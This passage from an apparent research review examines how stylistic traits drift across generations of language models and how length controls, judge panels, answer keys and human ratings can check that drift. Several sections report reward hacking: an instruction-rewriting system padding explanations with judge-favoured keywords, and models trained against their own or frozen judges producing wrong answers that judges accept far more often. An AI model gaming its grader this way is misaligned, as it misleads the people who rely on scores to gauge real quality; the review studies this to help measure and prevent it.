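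A saved prompt is an intermediate case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the scores from a judge. The judge heavily favoured certain keywords, and the system began requiring every explanation to begin with a standard opening full of them. The explanations scored higher but contained no more information. No weights changed here either, but the new instructions carried the judge's preferred keywords into later rounds.

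### Training the judge between rounds

In the self-rewarding experiments, the judge changed only because the writer did, but several recent methods also train the judge for its own role. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used one model to set tasks, another to solve them and a third to judge the solutions, and updated all three in each round. To stop the judge from learning its own opinions, they gave it pairs of answers ranked by how each was produced. They assumed that the solver's answer was better than one from the model that set the task, and that an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks was better than one written in a single attempt.

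Performance kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the rival methods got worse after two. Updating the judge also gave better overall results than keeping it fixed. These results measure how well the solver answered, so they don't show whether style came to influence the judge more or less. Answers assembled from parts are probably longer than answers written in one go, so the judge could have learned to reward length. The judge was a reward model from a different family than the solver, so the result may not hold when one model both answers and grades.

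Two other experiments reached opposite results on whether the model's ability improved. *VeriFine* (2026) trained a model that reasons about physical situations alongside its judge for three rounds, and the model's score from a fixed evaluator with reference answers rose from 60.6 to 71.6. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) ran up to six rounds on programming problems. The success rate on the training problems peaked at 69.6 per cent while success on a separate test fell. Updating the judge therefore does not guarantee better answers, and gains measured inside the training loop are poor evidence that the answers have improved.

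A single average can also hide changes in form. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had models with 72 billion parameters grade individual steps of their mathematical reasoning, from M1 to M4. The models remained good at judging, although they received no further training examples for it. Over the rounds, they used fewer steps but made each one longer, so a step count alone would suggest that the reasoning was getting more concise, while step length alone would suggest the opposite.

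In contrast to these loops, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used frozen judges to train small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with GRPO. The judges did not see the correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller student's wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16 per cent to about 47 per cent and roughly levelled off. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 45 to 99 per cent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) similarly found that acceptance rose without the answers improving in most of its runs where a model judged itself.

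Levelling off therefore also happens with judges that don't change, and the level can be very high when the judge is weak. A model can also exploit a judge without writing longer answers. In the one pairing where Wang compared lengths, the wrong answers that the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens and the other answers averaged 183. Tracking only length would have shown almost no drift there, even though the judge had come to accept nearly every wrong answer.

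## Which traits grow and which fade

Traits are hard to compare across studies because the models, prompts and training differ. A few experiments avoid this problem by tracking several traits through the same procedure.

### A telephone game with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of rewrites with six language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. Each chain began with one of 20 human texts, ranging from scientific abstracts to angry social media comments. The researchers asked a model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. No weights changed and no judge graded the texts, so any drift came from how the models rewrote what they read.

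Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text was to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity was a score from −1 to 1 for how negative or positive the words were. Difficulty was an estimate of the years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters.

#### Where a trait settles

An attractor is a value towards which chains drift from many different starting points. To locate it, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a trait's value after 50 steps from its value in the original text:

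final value = I + s × initial value.

If another 50 steps have the same effect, the equation applies again, with the final value as the new starting point. As long as *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to a value that no longer changes:

position = I ÷ (1 − s).

The strength of the pull is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, every chain ends at the same value regardless of where it began, and at 0, the differences between the original texts remain in full.

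Suppose that *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.4. The position is then 1,000 characters and the strength is 0.6. In 50 steps, the model lengthens a text of 200 characters to 680 and shortens one of 3,000 to 1,800, so whether a trait grows depends partly on where it starts. If the pull is constant, each step covers only about 2 per cent of the remaining distance, which would be hard to detect in a single rewrite.

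#### Which traits moved most

Perez and colleagues found an attractor, a level toward which a trait tends to move, for every combination of model, instruction and trait. This tendency was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell almost to zero in nearly all the texts. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B. Positivity settled at a higher level when models continued a text or took inspiration from it than when they rephrased it.

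Texts moved away from their starting point most strongly when the model was told to continue them and least when it was told to rephrase them. In one example, GPT-3.5 started with a furious message from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had mocked his service. After 50 rephrasings, the message still rejected the friendship, but in two measured sentences, while 50 continuations turned it into a tribute to a dead friend.

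Part of this difference follows from the design. When a model continued a text, it passed on only the continuation, so the original text was no longer in the chain after the first step. In a cleaner test, the researchers kept the instruction almost the same and varied how much Llama 3 8B could change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom strengthened the pull on every trait except length. This fits the theory of idealised learners, in which expectations have more influence when the data constrain the learner less.

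Post-training can also move an attractor. The fine-tuned versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B converged on shorter, more difficult texts than the base versions did. Two successive releases could therefore pull the same text towards different lengths, so a chain that ran through both would not drift steadily in one direction.

### Using a chain to find out what a model expects

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assume that a language model has a prior and use chains to recover it, whereas Perez and colleagues estimate where a chain settles without that assumption. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the prediction, and asked again. As in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, the predictions should follow the model's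 prior for lifespans after enough rounds. But here the researchers generated each new age themselves, so they knew exactly how the data arose.

In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's probability of landing on heads. The researchers used that estimate to generate the next ten flips for GPT-4 to judge, forming a chain. The 100 chains started at probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but after 12 rounds most were close to 0 or 1, as they are when people do the task.

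GPT-4 could reach these extremes without preferring them. A model that simply repeated the proportion of heads it had just seen would also reach them, because once all ten flips are heads, tails can never return. By a rough calculation, 60 to 70 per cent of such chains would be stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 rounds. The two explanations are equivalent in Bayesian terms, since a learner that copies the observed proportion behaves as if it expected coins that almost always land on the same side. Similarly, an uncommon stylistic habit can vanish from a chain through faithful copying of small samples, even if no model is biased against it.

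Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether a prior recovered from their chains could predict GPT-4's separate judgements about cause and effect. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treated all possibilities as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. The recovered prior therefore improved the predictions modestly. The tasks involved numbers, and nobody has yet shown that the method predicts which stylistic habits a model will drift towards.

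### Ten generations of training on model text

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tracked several features of language through a chain of models whose weights did change between generations. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original base model on them to make the next one. They ran ten generations with five random seeds in each condition.

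The researchers trained on all the passages in one condition, a random 70 per cent in another, and in the third the 70 per cent that communicated best, according to a larger LLaMA-2 model. That model scored how well a passage supported answers to questions, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

#### The order in which forms disappeared

Without a filter, rare constructions faded first. Guo and colleagues tracked 50 grammatical constructions in English. Those that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and clefts ("It was the wine that stained the shirt"), lasted until generation 4.2 on average, forms such as passives and comparatives until 6.1, and basic sentence patterns until 8.7. By the tenth generation, variety among the rarest quarter of constructions had fallen to 32 per cent of its original level, compared with 88 per cent for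 the most common quarter.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the first group vanished early because language models handle grammar better than they handle context. But more frequent constructions also lasted longer (r = 0.73), so rhetorical questions and clefts may have disappeared first mainly because they were rare.

Irregular verbs followed the same pattern. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" was still in use in the tenth. The share of regular forms among the English verbs rose from 62 to 87 per cent, and it also rose in German and Turkish. The English figure rose by 2 to 3 points each generation, so the trait was still growing after ten generations but not speeding up. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes a similar loss in earlier translation systems, where repeated training eliminated "présidentes", the feminine plural of the French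 word for president.

This growth happened despite the restarts, which had stopped most of the growth in Roe and colleagues' experiments. The most likely reason is that every restarted model has already learned regular endings, unlike the planted traits, and can easily extend them to a rare verb.

#### A structure that first improved

Guo and colleagues also measured compositional structure, which is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar grammatical forms. For example, "The guest gave a shirt to the host" and "The cook gave a plate to the waiter" describe the same kind of event and share a grammatical pattern. The score is the correlation, across many pairs of sentences, between how much the two sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in form.

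For LLaMA-2 without a filter, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, above the human-text average of 0.43, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A researcher who stopped after three generations would have concluded that self-training improved the language. Guo and colleagues argue that simplification first makes patterns more consistent and later removes the distinctions they expressed. To test whether the early rise came only from cleaning up messy human data, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was regular from the start. The score still rose before it fell, though only from 0.52 to 0.54.

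Random filtering made no detectable difference, with a final score of 0.33. Only the task-based filter preserved the structure, with a score of 0.48 in the tenth generation. It preserved irregular verbs less well; they still declined by 15 per cent, compared with 43 per cent without a filter. A reader understands "wringed" as easily as "wrung", so selecting passages for clear communication does little to protect a form whose value is mostly stylistic.

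### Style across public releases

Most people encounter generations of a language model as public releases rather than in experiments, which can hold the procedure constant. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, gave 500 prompts to successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A judge compared each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. Each score below is the share of prompts on which the model showed more of a trait than GPT-4o, minus the share on which it showed less.

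| Model | Bold and italics | Verbosity | Complimenting the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.11 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.32 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.34 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.43 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
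| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.71 | +0.74 | +0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.65 | +0.38 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.59 | +0.03 |

Bold and italics increased with every Claude release, although by less each time. In ChatGPT they increased sharply and then fell, and in Gemini they stayed high. Compliments fell in both ChatGPT and Gemini, and the latest models in all three families are close to GPT-4o on this trait. The scores measure how often a model exceeds GPT-4o, not by how much, so Gemini's score could have stayed level even if bold text kept increasing in answers that already had more of it than GPT-4o's.

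Em dash use also reversed, rising and then falling across three OpenAI models. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) compares essays on everyday topics written by twelve models. GPT-4o used 4.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 10.6, and GPT-5.4 used 1.4. The first two models alone would have suggested rapid growth. A sample of human essays averaged 3.2, with a range from 0.3 to 17.1. Most models wrote only ten essays per condition, so small differences mean little, but the rise and fall at OpenAI are both large.

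#### Favourite words

Language models' characteristic words mostly change from one generation to the next. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 research abstracts and write titles for them. Newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate", which were once typical of ChatGPT, and some often used "via" and "beyond" in titles. In real abstracts, "together" first became rarer and then more common, probably because older and newer models differ in how much they use it.

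*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) found a similar turnover in nearly 400,000 Korean abstracts, where the words most typical of language models changed between 2025 and 2026. Lee compared these abstracts with ones written by five models. A Korean model from late 2024 used the words that had peaked that year, which suggests that vocabulary depends more on when a model appeared than on which company made it. Five models are too few to establish this, but *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that models from the same company usually did not group together by style. They should group together if each model inherited its style mainly from its predecessor.

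Some words last from one model generation to the next. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) reports that 17 verbs were among the fifty most frequent for all four models tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini. Some of these may simply be verbs that any statistics report needs. Druck compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra and found that fewer than half of the habits occurred in both, which is also consistent with some habits surviving and others being replaced.

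#### Why releases are poor evidence about compounding

Developers change a model's style on purpose. Freeburg notes that Sam Altman has acknowledged that OpenAI adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to users' preferences. OpenAI also withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much and removed the reward behind the creature words. Freeburg attributes the low figure for GPT-5.4 to deliberate tuning, which is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it for that model.

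A model's style can change substantially within a single generation. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and entered an experimental version in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found that the experimental version was more verbose on almost every prompt (+0.97) and used more bold and italics (+0.96). Comparing two successive releases could not show whether the developer chose a change like this or the model inherited a bias from its judge.

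Deliberate changes also skew the record of how style shifts across releases, because developers are most likely to remove habits that users notice, and users are most likely to notice habits that have grown. A trait that fades between releases may therefore have been strongly amplified until developers intervened. A trait that grows steadily may only reflect what the developer liked. To distinguish these cases from amplification or fading caused by grading, outsiders would need a list of the intentional style changes in each release, or a version trained without them.

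### Comparing the traits

The table combines these results with those from earlier experiments. The last column rates the evidence for the direction in that kind of loop.

| Trait | Direction | Kind of loop | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Fades almost to zero | Rewriting, weights fixed | Strong: six models agree |
| Positivity | Settles higher when instructions are open-ended | Rewriting, weights fixed | Moderate: level varies by model |
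| Length | Up or down, depending on the model | Rewriting, weights fixed | Moderate |
| Length | Grows, then levels off in the longest detailed run | Self-rewarding, carry-over | Moderate: no growth on harder prompts |
| Effusive or superstitious tone (planted) | Grows | DPO, carry-over | Fairly strong, but one small model |
| The same planted tones | Mostly persist or fade | Copying text, mostly restarts | Fairly strong |
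| Right-leaning news | Grows, then levels off | Copying text | Moderate: the text also deteriorated |
| Regular verb forms | Grow for ten generations | Copying text, restart | Fairly strong: two models, three languages |
| Rare constructions | Fade | Copying text, restart | Fairly strong, English only |
| Compositional structure | Rises, then falls | Copying text, restart | Moderate, English only |
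| Creature words | Grew over several releases | Public releases | Strong for the reward's role, weak for compounding |
| Bold and italics | Grow, reverse or stay level | Public releases | Good measurements, unknown causes |
| Em dashes | Rise, then fall at OpenAI | Public releases | Weak: few essays |
| Favourite words | New ones replace old ones | Public releases | Moderate |

One proposal is that traits grow when they are easy to produce, many judges favour them, and they do not harm coherence. Length and layout fit best. A model can easily add a heading or another paragraph without becoming incoherent, and both people and judges reward such additions. In one set of comparisons that Findeis and colleagues analysed, GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers was 0.38 on the scale used for releases, compared with about 0.31 for expert annotators. Answers grew longer in the self-rewarding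 experiments. But ChatGPT's answers became much shorter and plainer with GPT-5.1, so even a trait that meets all three conditions can shrink when a developer intervenes.

A trait can grow without broad approval among judges. A single reward was enough to spread mentions of goblins, and DPO strengthened planted tones although no judge compared the answers. Regular verb forms also grew without a judge. When models copy text, a better predictor of growth is whether a trait is already common or fits a pattern the learner knows. Clefts and rhetorical questions faded because they were rare and nothing selected for them, even though they are harmless and easy to write.

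Some planted traits and GPT-2's political bias grew even as the writing became incoherent, so coherence does not reliably limit a trait's growth inside a loop. Coherence matters mainly when a developer decides whether to release a model.

The least tested part of the proposal is whether traits grow more when they are easier to produce. None of these experiments varied how hard a trait was to produce while keeping the judge's preference for it constant. Researchers could do this by running otherwise identical loops that give equal rewards to an easy habit, such as opening with a compliment, and a demanding one, such as writing every answer in verse. If ease matters, the compliments should spread faster. Without such a test, researchers can't rule out that the growth of length and layout is due entirely to how strongly judges reward them.

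## Whether outside judges and checks stop the drift

If answers get longer and more heavily formatted because judges reward those features, developers can try to cancel that reward or use something other than the judge to decide which answers are better. Both approaches need a standard from outside the chain of models. Standards differ in which biases they can correct, and the biases they miss can still build up over the generations.

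### Correcting a known bias

The simplest outside check is a measurement such as a character count, which means the same thing in every generation even if the judge's scoring changes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a form of self-rewarding training that uses answer length to decide between close scores. For each prompt, a Llama 3 8B model wrote seven answers and scored each one up to eleven times. The researchers then chose the shortest answer in a top tier of scores as the preferred one and the longest in a bottom tier as the rejected one, instead of pairing the highest scorer with the lowest.

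A setting called ρ fixes each tier's width as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst scores, and length plays no part if ρ is 0. Suppose the scores for one prompt run from 2.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.1. The top tier then runs from 4.6 to 4.8, so a 200-word answer that scores 4.65 beats a 400-word answer that scores 4.8.

With this control, the average length of answers on AlpacaEval grew only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters over four rounds. In the original self-rewarding experiment, which had no such control, answers more than doubled in length in two rounds.

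Win rates need a similar correction, because the GPT-4 judge that AlpacaEval uses also favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate against a baseline model would be if both wrote answers of the same length. They fit the judge's choices with

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + question term.

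The model term represents the general quality of the model's answers, and the question term allows for some questions suiting the baseline better than others. φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. To adjust the win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero. If the other two terms add up to −0.4 and length adds 0.8, the adjustment lowers the win rate from 60 to 40 per cent.

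Dubois and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the instruction, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, while its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

The adjustment needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If several generations of training have made every answer long, the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. The baseline also sets the standard for length, so a developer who replaced the baseline with each new release would let that standard drift too.

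The Meta-Rewarding researchers reran the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding with different values of ρ, starting each time from the same third-round model.

| Fourth round of self-rewarding | Answer length | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 1,967 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| No length control (ρ = 0) | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
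| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

Without the control, the ordinary win rate rose but the adjusted rate did not, so the apparent progress came from longer answers. The adjusted rates are too close to show that the control improved quality, but it apparently did no harm. The right setting depends on the judge. When the researchers also trained the model to judge better, answers still grew longer at ρ = 0.3, and the researchers needed ρ = 0.4 to prevent it. A developer would have to keep measuring length and changing the setting.

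The control also doesn't change the judge's preferences, and other biases can still grow. To improve its judging, the model compared pairs of its own verdicts and trained on the winners. After one round of this training, the verdict that gave the higher score won 98 per cent of comparisons, up from 63 per cent. When the scores were equal, the model chose whichever verdict came first 88 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent. Both biases grew from one generation of the judge to the next, although they concern high scores and order rather than style.

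Developers can also correct the judge directly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then fine-tuned reward models on pairs of answers with the exaggerated version marked as worse. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Like the length control, this method works only for biases that someone has already identified, and a list made before November 2025 would probably not have included goblins.

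### Adding more judges

A panel of judges can reduce biases that nobody has identified, if the judges do not share them. Suppose every judge adds 0.6 points for a bulleted list, and each also has an individual bias for or against lists that varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaging ten judges' scores reduces the individual variation to about 0.16 points, but the panel still adds 0.6 points for a list. In the simple model of restart and carry-over, a panel would mainly reduce *k*, the judges' self-preference, and leave their shared taste *a* unchanged.

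*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much differences between individual judges can matter. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers, and each judge's choices produced a chess-style rating for every model. A small neural network then adjusted how much each comparison counted, partly according to how closely the answers resembled the judge's own. It was trained, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

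After the adjustment, the judges' average correlation with human rankings on 100 new prompts rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The judges' ratings of their own answers had ranged from 21 per cent below to 56 per cent above the average from the other judges. That range narrowed to between 15 per cent below and 4 per cent above.

The improvement depends on the judges having biases that point in different directions. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges prefer wordy answers, the average score will favor them too, and the method may reinforce that preference. The correlation with human rankings might not reveal a shared bias. If all ten models used headings about equally often, every judge could reward headings too much and still rank the models correctly.

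#### How many opinions a panel contains

Shared errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. However many judges join, this figure cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges would not raise that figure above 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others. The answers to these questions don't depend on style, but the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on pairs of chatbot answers.

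Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 such pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
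| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A panel of three strong models from different companies provided barely more independent judgment than a single model. Adding weaker models made the panel's judgments more independent but slightly less accurate, so a developer who chooses judges for accuracy may end up with several that give much the same opinion.

Some of the correlation between strong judges' errors may come from wrong answer labels. If 4 per cent of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent errors on 5 per cent of pairs, the judges' errors would still appear correlated at about 0.40. These measurements also combine every kind of error, so they do not show how much of the overlap comes from shared stylistic biases.

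Giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors has so far helped little. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models failed on the same questions beyond what question difficulty would predict. Judges tended to be less reliable when they approved answers from models that shared their failures (rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 on two measures). Weighting three judges by both accuracy and overlap raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7 to 88.2 per cent, but weighting them by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1 per cent.

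Outside judges may be more useful against traits that cannot be seen in the answers, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer of such traits when the judge came from another model family.

#### When the strongest bias wins

Mixing models with different biases does not guarantee a result in the middle. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) simulated chains of learners in which half expected 67 per cent of sentences to follow a grammatical rule and half expected 9 per cent. The average expectation was 38 per cent, but the chains settled at 27 per cent. Each learner saw ten sentences. The first group's prior carried as much weight as three sentences and the second group's as much as eleven, so the sentences they saw shifted the first group's expectations more.

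A small minority of learners can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95 per cent of learners had no preference and 5 per cent strongly favoured the rule. The average expectation was about 52 per cent, yet almost 80 per cent of sentences eventually followed the rule.

Navarro and colleagues found a similar pattern with people. They asked Americans and Australians who would win the 2016 Australian election, after a friend who had been drinking suggested an answer. Most Americans took the friend's advice, while most Australians ignored it. The researchers then used these answers to simulate chains in which each person's answer became the next person's advice. Even when Australians made up only 10 to 20 per cent of a chain, their favourite, Malcolm Turnbull, was the most common answer. The stubborn minority was better informed in this case, but an equally stubborn minority that knew no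 more than the majority would have the same effect. Equally strong biases in opposite directions can balance out.

These results apply most directly to models that learn from one another's text. The judges on a panel do not learn from each other, but one judge's strong preference can still decide the outcome if the developer averages their scores. Suppose one judge scores a list 3 points higher than a paragraph, and two judges each score it 1 point lower. The average favours the list by a third of a point, whereas a majority vote would favour the paragraph.

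### Checking answers against a key

When questions have known answers, developers can check whether the answers a judge approves are correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports such a check on school mathematics. A small Qwen3 model answered each question several times and judged its own answers without seeing the solution. The researcher then trained the model with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and used the known answers only to measure the results.

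After two rounds, the model accepted 94 per cent of its own answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 72 per cent, but its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Its wrong answers had become more convincing, and judges that took no part in the training also accepted more of them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3 4B) | 65% | 91% |
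| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Larger relative (Qwen3 14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one training run, and the panel's average over three runs was higher, at 65 per cent. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Even if the three judges had made their errors independently, they would all have accepted about 47 per cent of the wrong answers, because each accepted so many. When the researcher used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel ended up accepting 73 per cent of wrong answers.

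The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. It then accepted 1.2 per cent, even though it could see the other answer throughout, compared with 71.9 per cent when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. When this check served as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The check prevented false approval, but it did not make the model more accurate at mathematics.

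The 74-point gap between approval and accuracy is larger than most developers would see, because the researcher deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without extended reasoning. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only 9 points when the model could reason normally and started with 84 per cent of its answers correct. Committing to an answer first also works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming problems, it made the smallest judge less reliable.

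Length control would not have prevented the problem, because the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. The researcher repeated the experiment with a Gemma model. In three of five runs, approval rose but accuracy did not, and answers became longer.

A check like this gives two correct answers the same score even if their styles differ. If a developer adds a judge's score to encourage readable answers too, the judge's style preferences determine which of the two answers scores higher.

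The study leaves open-ended answers to future work. Having the judge write its own answer before grading could even backfire on essays, because the judge might give higher marks to those that resemble its own.

### Asking people

People can rate answers to open-ended questions, but they have stylistic preferences too. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues created, models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time. Reward models disagreed with people about only about 15 per cent of these pairs, so people probably chose the list at least three quarters of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. The researchers treat these preferences as human choices, although the collection combines several datasets.

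Soumik's two annotators showed a weaker preference, choosing formatted answers 57 per cent of the time. The margin of error was about 13 points either way, so they may have had no preference.

Evidence on length is similarly mixed. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 per cent. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing models, cautions that some voters may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

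People and language model judges differ most clearly over flattery. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the model judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and people chose it about half the time. New human ratings should therefore limit flattery, but they could encourage lists.

A mild human preference can also build up if developers repeatedly select by it. In Ferbach and colleagues' model with very many candidates per prompt, raters who choose formatted answers 57 per cent of the time would raise the share of formatted answers from 50 to 80 per cent in five rounds. In practice, people might start to object once formatting became excessive, and a comparison between one formatted and one plain answer would not show this. Experience with AlpacaEval suggests that people are at least harder to exploit than model judges. According to Dubois and colleagues,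 its designers originally did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases, but models then gained from the judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### Anchors for questions of style

Style has no single correct answer to check against, although developers can check whether a model followed some instructions about form, such as a word limit or a request to avoid lists. For other aspects of style, they can count a feature and compare it with a target, such as its frequency in good human answers. The target stays the same when the judge changes, but developers must first choose which features to count, and a model that can no longer raise its score with longer answers may start adding headings instead.

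Human ratings are most informative about style when the two answers differ only in form. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small trusted set of examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. Such pairs could do this for style, and about 400 human choices would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the developer gave the same pairs to every new judge, the results would also show whether its stylistic preferences were stronger than the previous generation's.

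Neither mixing human text into each round of training nor restarting from the original model requires anyone to identify a bias in advance. However, human text has its own stylistic biases, and a restart does not block a style that passes through the training data.
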